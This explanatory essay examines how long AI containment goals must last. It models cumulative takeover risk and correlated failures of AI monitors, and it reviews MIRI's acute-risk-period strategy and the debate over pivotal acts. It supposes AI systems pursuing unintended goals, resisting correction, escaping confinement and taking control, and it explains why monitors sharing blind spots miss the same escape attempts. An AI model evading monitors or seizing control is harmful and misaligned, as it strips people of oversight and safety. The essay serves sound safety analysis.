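# Acute Risk Period or Permanent Safety: The Time Horizon of AI Containment Goals

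## Why a containment goal needs a time horizon

AI containment is the effort to keep AI systems from gaining irreversible control over humanity. Many AI researchers expect AI systems to outperform people at most intellectual work, and some worry that such systems could pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. Proposed remedies range from tightly secured data centres to an international ban on building such systems. They also differ in how long the protection has to last, which is called the containment horizon. A containment goal has no definite meaning without one.

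Whether a containment regime succeeds depends on its goal, including the period the goal covers. Suppose that governments set up a regime that leaves a 0.5% chance of AI takeover each year. If the goal is to prevent takeover for ten years, the regime will probably succeed, since it has about a 95% chance of lasting the decade. If the goal is to keep the risk below one in a million per year, the same regime fails from the first day, because the risk is 5,000 times too high. If the goal is to prevent takeover forever, the regime will almost certainly fail eventually, since it has a 61% chance of lasting a century without a takeover but less than a 1% chance of lasting a millennium.

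The 0.5% is a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The 5% chance of failing the ten-year test is a cumulative risk, the chance that catastrophe happens at some point during a period. "Catastrophe" here means existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as life under machines that nobody can switch off.

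Over short periods, it is easy to convert a monthly hazard into a cumulative risk in one's head, because the hazards nearly add up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which comes to about 11% over a year. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers as one option a cap on the existential risk that each frontier company may run, for example 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors.

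A cap of 1% a month limits the rate of risk but not the total, so whether it is strict or reckless depends on how many months it covers. The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task would take 18 months. A company that stayed at the cap for those 18 months would run a cumulative risk of about 17%. The cap would probably slow the work down, and the total could then be higher because the company would spend more months at the cap. Over ten years, it would reach about 70%.

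"Containment" has a narrow sense and a broad one. The narrow sense is confinement, which means restricting what an existing system can reach and do. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university handout on the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses this sense when it lists "capability containment" and "motivation selection" (shaping what a system wants) as the two ways of controlling an intelligent system. It also explains why Bostrom distrusts confinement for a superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Such a system would probably see ways of manipulating the world that the people confining it had missed.

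The broad sense also includes preventing anyone from creating such a system. Both senses are relevant to time horizons because either kind of containment can lapse, as when a system escapes or a country leaves a treaty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advocate prevention, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. These positions can be consistent, because a treaty with no expiry date can still have an exit condition, which is an event or state of affairs that allows people to relax or end containment. A ten-year pause with only a deadline ends after ten years whether or not anyone has learned how to make AI safe, while a ban that lasts until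 a safe method is found might end in three years or never.

### State risk and step risk

Whether a finite horizon makes sense depends on how the danger is distributed over time. The usual terms for describing this come from Bostrom's 2014 book, though EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes a few earlier mentions of the idea. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids are the standard example. Unless somebody can deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen.

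A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, calls this transition risk. The standard example in AI is the launch of a superintelligence.

The risks in the two examples also differ enormously in size. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* describes a species-destroying impact as extremely rare, and McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites Ord's estimate of about one in a million per century. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but warned that the number was very uncertain. On this picture, however, the AI risk occurs only once, while the asteroid risk keeps accumulating indefinitely.

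Bostrom has more recently put the same contrast in medical terms. A patient with severe heart disease can forgo treatment and face a small daily risk of death that adds up. Bypass surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it goes well, the patient gains many better years.

A bounded containment goal makes good sense if AI danger is mainly a step risk, one that comes from making a particular transition. Containment then has to last only until somebody can make that transition safely. If the danger is mainly a state risk, one that persists for as long as the situation does, each further year adds risk, and a ten-year goal leaves out the eleventh year, which may be exactly as dangerous as the tenth.

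According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's 2014 book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI itself. The EA Forum entry reaches a similar view on more general grounds. It argues that most existential risk comes from human activity and that such risks tend to be step risks, so most of the danger probably lies in transitions. The second premise has exceptions, since McAleese counts nuclear war, a human-made risk, as a state risk.

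A more serious difficulty is what happens after the step. McAleese argues that total risk would probably stop rising once a superintelligence existed, because either the catastrophe would already have happened or an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals match those its makers intended) could prevent all further catastrophes. But the first superintelligence might turn out well and still lack the power or the authority to stop other companies from training their own, any of which might turn out badly. The world would then face a new state risk after taking the step, and a containment goal that expired at the launch would have expired too early.

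Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no specific moment when anyone launches superintelligence, only a continuous process of small advances and deployments. He thinks the structure of the argument still holds, and it may well hold for the question of when to launch. But a gradual launch matters more for the choice of time horizon, because a long series of small steps, each with a small chance of going wrong, looks much like a state risk to anyone living through it, and its end is harder to spot.

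Gan's model includes both state hazard and step hazard, so there is no need to choose between them. State hazard accrues every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, because the longer people use a deployed model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard accrues with every unit of capability gained, regardless of speed. Slowing development by itself therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. The slowdown helps only if safety research in the extra time makes later models less dangerous. A full pause prevents further step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard from existing models continues.

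A halt also creates its own state risk, because it can fail in any year. A signatory might cheat, or a new government might withdraw. So part of the step risk that the halt postpones becomes a yearly risk that somebody will take the step anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that building a superintelligence carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, that a halt has a 1% chance of breaking in any given year, and that when it breaks somebody promptly builds one at the original risk. In its first year the halt carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the same as the regime imagined at the start. The cumulative risk is about 5% after ten years and about 32% after a century. Given unlimited time, it climbs towards the original 50%, but no higher, because half of the failures turn out well and end the danger. The halt gains a great deal of time, which may be valuable in itself for people alive today.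 It lowers the eventual total risk only if, while it holds, building a superintelligence becomes safer or the halt becomes harder to break.

### Forecasts have horizons too

A good forecast of AI risk would help determine how long containment has to last, but it would not settle the question, because the forecast itself covers only a limited period and gives no information about the risk after that.

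In November 2026, for example, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the warning in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

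Christiano said that he had no quantitative model and that any number he gave for the risk of AI takeover would be a subjective opinion. His best-known figure, a chance of takeover "something like a coin flip", applied only if companies built AI along the fastest and easiest path, and he hoped the real probability was much lower. He still thought the risk remained exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

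He also said that one could give different horizons for different events, and he gave several. In the first lecture, he saw meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in the second he gave the period as six to 18 months. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September, two months before the lectures, he estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

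Those two figures express a single opinion over two horizons, and together they imply that the annual risk rises. After a first year at 4%, the next two have to average about 6% each for the total to reach 15%. The estimates don't cover anything after the third year. If the danger ended then, the risk over ten years would still be 15%. If it continued at 6% a year, the ten-year risk would be about 44%. Both outcomes fit the forecast equally well, but they call for very different containment plans.

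The lectures contain a few hints about which of them Christiano has in mind, but none is decisive. He said that "much of the risk is further out", which could mean late in the three years or after them. BetaKit also reports that he thought another ten years of AI progress was reasonably likely before any slowdown. If danger comes with new capability, as in Gan's step hazard, then a decade of progress is hard to reconcile with a danger that stops after three years. But progress could also bring better defences, so this is suggestive at most.

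Forecasts are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Christiano's 15% is for loss of control within three years, so the two figures alone cannot show whether he and Hubinger roughly agree. Sceptical views can have a time horizon too. According to the same report, the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the short term, which leaves the long term open.

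Anyone who sets a containment goal therefore has to decide what counts as success over time, and there are three main answers. Some say containment succeeds if humanity gets through the acute risk period, when someone could cause an existential catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Others say it succeeds only if it leads to existential security, Ord's term for existential risk being low and staying low. Still others set no end point and ask that the risk stay tolerable each year for as long as there is anything to contain.

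## How small risks add up over years and deployments

All three goals limit risk over some stretch of time, so choosing between them requires knowing how yearly risks accumulate. In the simplest case, the risk of catastrophe, r, is the same every year. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − r, the chance of surviving two years is (1 − r)^2, and the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T. The cumulative risk over T years is 1 − (1 − r)^T.

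When r is small, (1 − r)^T is almost equal to e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. This approximation is useful because it depends only on the risk multiplied by the time. A risk of 1% a year for 100 years and a risk of 0.1% a year for 1,000 years both give a product of 1, so each leaves about a 37% chance of survival. The table gives the chance of survival for three constant risks.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
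|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.0001% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year to decide how much weight to give future costs. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at this rate, the chance of extinction within 5,000 years is 99.3%.

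The required level of confidence matters as much as the length of time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) shows that if the hazard is constant, the tasks an agent can complete with 80% confidence are only about a third as long as those it can complete with 50% confidence. By the same calculation, a containment regime with an even chance of lasting a century has an 80% chance of lasting about 32 years and a 99% chance of lasting about 17 months.

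Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that for humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of surviving for a billion years, a constant existential risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many of the people who write about existential risk put this century's figure at 15% to 20%. Thorstad concludes that cumulative risk is a misleading target, since people alive today can lower the risk in nearby centuries but have little control over distant ones. This is a fair objection to permanent containment goals, but it is weaker for goals that cover a few decades, because the people who set up a containment regime may still be running it.

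### Risk per deployment

Some dangers depend on how often people use a system rather than how long it has existed. If each of n deployments independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a risk of 0.01% per deployment and 10,000 deployments, the chance is about 63%.

Testing can easily miss a risk of this size. A developer who tried the same system 1,000 times before release would see no failure about 90% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in public use answer billions a day. To find the total risk when some uses are riskier than others, they multiply together each use's chance of going well and subtract the result from 1. In their experiments, the total risk could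 be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

Risk adds up across companies too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which regulation lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during the final stretch of development from 75% at full speed to around 40%. The group calculates that, with three frontier companies, the lower figure means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. At that rate, the three companies would run a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months, compared with 17% for one company alone.

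### Shared flaws and near misses

The 63% figure depends on the deployments being independent, meaning that a good outcome in one does not change the odds for the next. Copies of a single AI model are unlikely to be independent, because they share the same flaws.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. The flaw would make one deployment in 100 fail, and nothing else causes failures. The average risk per deployment is 0.01%, but the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 deployments is only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the model has no flaw. If it does have the flaw, about 100 of those deployments will fail.

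For a given average risk, shared flaws make it less likely that anything goes wrong but more likely that many things go wrong together. This clustering lowers the risk of catastrophe if a single failure is enough to cause one, but greatly raises it if several safeguards must fail at the same moment. For example, three independent monitors that each miss 1% of escape attempts would all miss the same attempt one time in a million, while three copies of one monitor with the same blind spot would all miss it one time in 100.

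*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much AI models' errors overlap. In the study, small language models answered two-choice questions about common misconceptions and bet on the answers. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. A group of N agents whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, so ten agents running on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, and a group of 40 was no more accurate than one agent. When the agents ran on different models, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

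Buying models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate what the models have in common, because each error is the gap between a model's forecast and an outcome that is the same for all three. Even unrelated forecasters would show some correlation if they hedged. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out more generally that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on how they define independence. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. None of this work measures catastrophic failures, but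 it is a reason to distrust any safety estimate that multiplies the failure rates of several AI monitors as if they were independent.

Learning from near misses also breaks independence, but in this case it lowers the total risk. Suppose that, across the 10,000 deployments with a 0.01% risk each, near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes. If the first near miss leads developers to make fixes that cut the remaining risk by 90%, the total risk falls from 63% to about 17%. More than half of that 17% comes from catastrophes that happen before any near miss.

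That remaining risk seriously limits learning from experience. The AI Futures Project wants risk assessments to look forward because an assessment after the event is useless when one failure is irreversible. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a mathematical paper on what it would take for anything to last for ever, similarly contrasts species with civilisations. A species can learn by trial and error because some of its many members survive the errors, but a single civilisation has to predict and avoid every lethal danger.

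### When the hazard falls

A constant risk above zero makes eventual catastrophe certain, but a falling risk may not. The chance of surviving a period is e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the hazard added up over that period. For a constant hazard rate r over a time T, H equals rT.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and survival, shows that a civilisation has some chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever if the cumulative hazard H is finite, and none if it is infinite. The same result holds in medical statistics, where the usual term for the chance that the event never happens is the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021).

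Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls continuously at 5% a year, halving about every 14 years. The hazard summed over all future years is 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.2), about 82%. Eubanks expresses such results as "years at risk". Here the whole future carries the same risk as 20 years at the starting rate, and nearly all of that risk falls in the first century. If the hazard fell at only 1% a year, the future would carry as much risk as 100 years at the starting rate, and the chance of surviving forever would drop to 37%.

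A hazard can also keep falling, but too slowly to prevent eventual disaster. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and is proportional to 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of years elapsed. After nine years it is down to 0.1%, and after 99 years to 0.01%. But the sum of the yearly hazards has no upper limit, so the chance of survival still approaches zero over time.

The chance of survival on this curve falls toward zero extremely slowly, however. The chance of surviving T years is (1 + T)^(−0.01), which is still 87% after a million years and doesn't reach 50% for about 10^30 years. For roughly the first 480 million years, survival is more likely on this curve than on the one that leaves a permanent 82% chance, because its hazard falls much faster at the start.

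Finally, some of the risk may never go away. Suppose the 5% decline applies to most of the hazard, but a further 0.01% a year is permanent. That permanent risk has little effect over a century, a large effect over 10,000 years, and a decisive effect over a million years.

| Hazard | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | 37% | practically zero | practically zero | zero |
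| 1%, falling at 5% a year | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% × 1/(1 + t) | 95% | 91% | 87% | zero |
| 1%, falling at 5% a year, plus a constant 0.01% | 81% | 30% | practically zero | zero |

Eubanks shows how a small constant risk can defeat an otherwise excellent plan. If someone keeps data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year, replaces those that fail, and adds one more drive every year, the data have about a 29% chance of surviving for ever. But this works only if the drives fail independently. Any fixed yearly chance of losing them all at once, such as in a comet strike, reduces the data's chance of surviving for ever to zero.

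Two policies can also look alike from year to year even though the hazard adds up to a finite sum under one and an infinite sum under the other. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology grows more dangerous over time while safeguards improve on their own schedule. The hazard might fall in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^1.5 with moderate technological growth and 1/(1 + t)^0.5 with faster growth. It declines every year in both cases, but its sum is finite only with moderate growth, so only moderate growth leaves any chance of permanent survival.

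"For ever" is not quite literal, because natural disasters also pose a risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, citing earlier work, put that risk below one extinction in 870,000 years, and they count it as success if humanity avoids destroying itself until a natural disaster ends it. A goal with a horizon of a century, or even several thousand years, requires only a small total risk within that period, not a finite sum over all time. A hazard curve that approaches zero in the limit can meet that requirement. People who define success as existential security also need a good reason to expect the real hazard to fall at all.

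### When nobody knows the rate

So far we have treated the hazard rate as known, but nobody knows the real rate. Putting an average of the plausible rates into the formula gives the wrong answer.

Suppose the true annual risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The chance of surviving a century is about 99% at the lower rate and about 13% at the higher one, so the overall chance is their average, 56%. A constant risk at the average rate, about 1% a year, would give only 36%. Over a thousand years, the two methods give 45% and 0.004%. The average rate is misleading because it gives the 2% rate the same weight every year, even though the true risk is less likely to be 2% the longer survival continues.

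For the same reason, surviving should lower one's estimate of the risk. After a century without catastrophe, the chance that the true rate is 0.01% rises from 50% to 88%, because such a century is much more likely at that rate. The expected risk for the following year falls from about 1% to about 0.25%.

An estimate of risk can fall even though nothing has become safer. If the true rate was 2%, it is still 2%, and only the estimate has changed. Demographers have long known a version of this effect. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes how the people, animals or machines at highest risk tend to drop out of a group first, so the group's death rate can fall while the risk to each individual stays the same. Anyone deciding whether to relax containment would need to know whether the risk itself fell or only the estimate, because removing improved safeguards could raise the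 risk again, whereas safeguards may never have been necessary if the danger was always small.

A decade of survival is weak evidence in either case. In the same example, it raises the chance that the lower rate is the true one only from 50% to 55%. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlements, reaches a similar conclusion about engineering. To have a 99% chance of lasting a century, a settlement needs a constant hazard of about 0.01% a year. A prototype that lasts ten years cannot establish a hazard that low, because a prototype 100 times more dangerous would also last ten years about 90% of the time.

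Some philosophers and scientists doubt that survival is evidence of low risk when the danger is extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that nobody could look back on their own species' extinction, so any observer would see a clean record, however high the risk had been. Similarly, a catch of large fish from a net with six-inch holes gives hardly any information about the small fish in the water.

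Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the fishing analogy leaves out half of the evidence. If people know they exist after many generations, the absence of a fatal event in their past gives them no further information. But existing after so many generations is far more likely if fatal events are rare, so it is itself evidence that they are. Thomas compares this to a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, which should leave anyone confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. The argument seems right, at least if the rate of fatal events stays fixed.

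In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) reach a pessimistic conclusion from a different argument about observers. A long-lived civilisation contains vastly more people than a short-lived one, so if long-lived civilisations were common, most people would find themselves in one that had already lasted a long time, and we don't. On one set of assumptions, this lowers humanity's chance of long-term survival from 50% to about 7%. The argument requires people to reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who actually exists. The three physicists disagree about a rival assumption that would cancel the effect completely. The argument also concerns a civilisation's whole future, so it offers little guidance on how reassuring ten quiet years under an AI treaty should be.

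### The same total on different curves

Two risks with the same total can differ in ways that matter for a containment goal. A single 20% risk and a risk of 0.22% a year for a century both come to about 20%. If the single risk is taken at the outset, the expected number of catastrophe-free years in the century is 80. With the yearly risk it is about 90, because any catastrophe tends to come later. The yearly risk also leaves time to change course. After 30 years, the accumulated risk is only about 6%, and people may have found a better approach by then. But the yearly risk continues after the century ends, and after a second century the total is about 36%. The choice between launching an advanced system and waiting depends partly on these differences.

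The curve that the real hazard follows depends on how dangerous each new generation of AI is, how well safeguards hold up and how quickly safety research progresses, so nobody can work it out from the formulas. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Modellers have to assume a figure, which can be very optimistic. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, a year of safety research at the ordinary level of effort cuts all later hazard by 64%. If a 1% yearly hazard fell at that pace for ever, the chance of permanent survival would be 99%.

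The same model also shows how much risk can depend on timing. Its full-speed case has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, but three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. Someone who had come through the first 15 months would still face a 65% risk, compared with 21% if the same cumulative hazard were spread evenly. Fifteen months without a catastrophe would not settle whether the hazard was late or even, but would be evidence that it was late, since the chance of getting through those months safely is 71% if the hazard comes late and 31% if it is even.

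## The view that success means getting through the acute risk period

If most of the danger from AI falls in a short period, it makes sense to focus on surviving that period and leave the larger decisions until afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, gave the main early statement of this view in a December 2017 fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2017).

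MIRI reasoned backwards from the outcome it wanted, asking how that outcome was most likely to come about and then asking the same about each answer, until it reached something people could already do. At least two readers mistook the resulting list for MIRI's own plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that the list was a forecast of how events would probably go if they went well. MIRI was working only on the last step on the list and was not trying to build advanced AI itself.

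### Why the deadline comes first

The chain of reasoning starts from the goal of a long-run future that is good for all sentient beings. MIRI thought nobody could yet say much with confidence about what such a future looks like or how to reach it. It also thought that anyone who rushed to lock in a favourite version would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out.

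Humanity therefore needs a stable period first, in which the people who will make these decisions can acquire the knowledge and abilities they lack. They might improve their own judgment, for example, or learn how to align AI systems that act with full autonomy. (Toby Ord's "long reflection" is a similar idea.)

The stable period, in turn, can't begin until the acute risk period ends. MIRI was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about as widely as people can. If AGI might cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, people have to respond in a hurry, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made in a hurry to turn out very badly. So it wanted people to deal with the urgent danger first and leave permanent decisions until they were no longer under time pressure.

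Suppose, using invented numbers, that a permanent settlement designed in five years has a 40% chance of turning out well, while one designed without time pressure has a 90% chance. If people have an 80% chance of ending the acute risk period first, the two-step route succeeds 72% of the time. It beats the rushed settlement as long as the chance of ending the acute risk period is above about 44%. That threshold is fairly low, but it depends heavily on the 90% estimate.

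The goal is bounded, but achieving it requires a lasting effect. If somebody stops every dangerous project and a new one starts five years later, the acute risk period has not ended. Whatever ends the acute risk period has to keep working throughout the stable period, and MIRI did not say how long that would be.

### A smaller task for the first AGI

MIRI expected that people would need a new technology to end the acute risk period. It thought several future technologies might work, but that AGI would arrive before any of them, so the most likely way to get one in time was to use AGI to develop it. On this view, people have to build AGI to protect themselves from it, which makes sense only if they can build a version that is much safer than the rest.

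Under MIRI's proposal, the first AGI would only have to carry out a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the acute risk period. It would not have to govern the world or work out what a good future looks like. MIRI called such a system a "minimal aligned AGI".

The argument for minimality is that each added capability is another thing developers have to align and could get wrong. If they had a 2% chance of getting each capability wrong, independently of the others, they would get all of ten capabilities right 82% of the time, but all of 50 only 36% of the time. Shared flaws would narrow this gap, because a mistake in the foundations could ruin a small system as easily as a large one. So Bensinger says that minimality adds a lot of value if the fundamentals are already really good.

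The phrase means an aligned AGI with minimal capabilities. Some readers misread it as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought that MIRI wanted developers to do the bare minimum of safety work and then deploy. MIRI instead wanted them to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and keep its capabilities as low as the task allows. Developers should not rely on those limited capabilities, since a good plan should still work, or at least fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than they intended.

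In the discussion of Bensinger's post, someone asked whether developers could leave a known problem unsolved and keep the system too small for the problem to appear. The reply was that a project would be in a really bad state if it had to rely on this for its first AGI. A system that did not look for solutions to problems its makers did not want solved would be more promising than one that looked and failed only because somebody had put obstacles in its way. So confinement is a poor substitute for alignment here, even though the system has to work for only a limited time.

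The remaining conditions concern the people who build the system. They would need a large enough lead over their rivals to spend substantial time on safety, as well as strong security, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good. MIRI's criteria for trustworthy leaders included not objecting if the technical staff had to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017, MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of its conditions.

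The builders would also have to understand what problems each part of the system was working on. MIRI thought this would be possible only if researchers steered towards suitable designs early, because it expected most kinds of AGI could not be aligned afterwards without years of delay. MIRI meant its own research to help with this step.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky called the sort of action that could end the acute risk period a "pivotal act". In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition from a 2015 article. It covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This is a guarded definition, meaning that its author expected people to stretch it and asked them not to. People can claim that almost any useful project has some indirect relevance to humanity's survival, and a term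 that covered all such projects would not help anyone choose between them.

The article gives the example of an AI that lets people run human researchers as very fast computer simulations. The simulated researchers could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment while little time passed outside. They might still fail, but their prospects would be completely different from those of researchers in a race. An AI that proved mathematical theorems would not qualify, even though mathematics is useful for alignment, because it would be only one contribution among many and the race would go on.

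Raemon complained that people had begun to call anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades a "pivotal act". Suppose somebody will build AGI in five years, but researchers need 15 years to learn to make it safe. A three-year delay would move the catastrophe from the fifth year to the eighth, while a ten-year delay would be just long enough if the researchers use the time and the 15-year estimate is right.

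Someone replying to Raemon made the same point in general terms. A six-year delay can be a pivotal act if it comes with a plan to secure the future afterward. Otherwise the delay has to last as long as necessary. They preferred this open-ended kind because predictions that people will achieve something very new by a set date are often wrong. In the terms used earlier for treaties, a pivotal delay needs an exit condition, and a date is enough only if there is good reason to think the condition will be met by then.

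Another commenter thought the whole concept was misleading. The commenter argued that nuclear power plants are usually made safe by many layers of defence rather than one heroic intervention. AI might likewise become safer through market incentives, better tools and changes in engineering culture, without any single event that looked decisive at the time. A defender of the concept answered that AGI is a new kind of event, so the usual history of complex systems is weak evidence about it, and that the world would not drift into safety.

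The arithmetic of cumulative risk partly supports the critic. Suppose a period carries a 75% risk of catastrophe and 20 separate measures each remove 10% of the remaining hazard. Together they cut the risk to about 16%, although none of them would count as a pivotal act. But this works only if the measures don't all fail for the same reason and the hazard ends with the period. If the hazard continues, the measures have given the world more time, but it still needs a way to end the hazard.

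### One actor or many

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had heard dozens of people say that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He objected to this version of the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022).

Critch thought that merely intending to do this would cause harm long before anyone could carry it out. Other companies would hear of the plan, perhaps from former employees. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race harder to reach AGI first. The team would have to recruit people who were willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and those people might start to distrust one another as the team grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressed to use it before their rivals could shut it down or defend themselves. That would bring back the time pressure that MIRI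 had wanted to remove.

Critch accepted two premises of the argument for such an act: that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. He denied that the first team has to stop the others by itself. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He even wanted humanity to have ways of shutting down a runaway AI in an emergency, as long as AGI developers were not the ones planning to build these shutdown methods.

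John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was unconvinced, because governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite having regulatory proposals and frightening demonstrations. He expected AI to be harder to ban, because its dangers are less obvious and the economic incentives are enormous. He also pointed out that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thought aiming to act alone made success more likely by multiple orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react.

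Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so the governments' chance could be at most 1% even if the lone project were certain to succeed. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that events were some evidence against his view, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, but he still did not expect a ban.

Another commenter asked what the victorious team would do next, since every government would regard it as an enemy and restart its own work as soon as it could. To prevent this, the team would need an AI that could defeat the world's armies, and the team would more or less have to become the world's government. An AI that could do all of this safely might be hardly any easier to build than one that was safe in general. Wentworth replied that a pivotal act need not provoke governments, but he offered only sketches that he said were not meant to be realistic.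 This seems to me the weakest point in the case for a minimal AGI, because a task that is simple to describe may still require enormous power.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a middle position, in which nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that happened to be able to carry one out perhaps should. He agreed that it would be dangerous for a team to act before it was sure its AI was aligned.

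Later in 2022, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch separated the result from the way of reaching it. A pivotal outcome is a change that puts humanity on a safe path. A single institution can impose that change through a pivotal act, or several states and companies can each bring about part of it through a pivotal process. His example was a much more secure internet, with a distributed system for shutting down rogue AI. Different countries could design, build and install the parts in stages, so nobody would have reason to fear that one laboratory was about to change the world all at once. Critch argued that this was safer and more practical than relying on one institution, but he did not predict that humanity would manage it.

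Critch also quoted with approval Yudkowsky's argument that even a minimal AGI able to stop everyone else from building AGI would be dangerous, because the task takes too much power for an AI to do it and still be safe merely by being weak. Critch took this as a reason not to rely on any single actor, while Yudkowsky took it as a reason to solve alignment for a powerful system, because he thought people could not stop others without one.

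Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example sounded mild only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused to take part. In the discussion of Critch's post, Bensinger argued that a project that avoids drastic action is "safer" in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it may still make a disaster more likely overall. He compared this to American regulators blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to stop discussing pivotal acts, in case one proved necessary.

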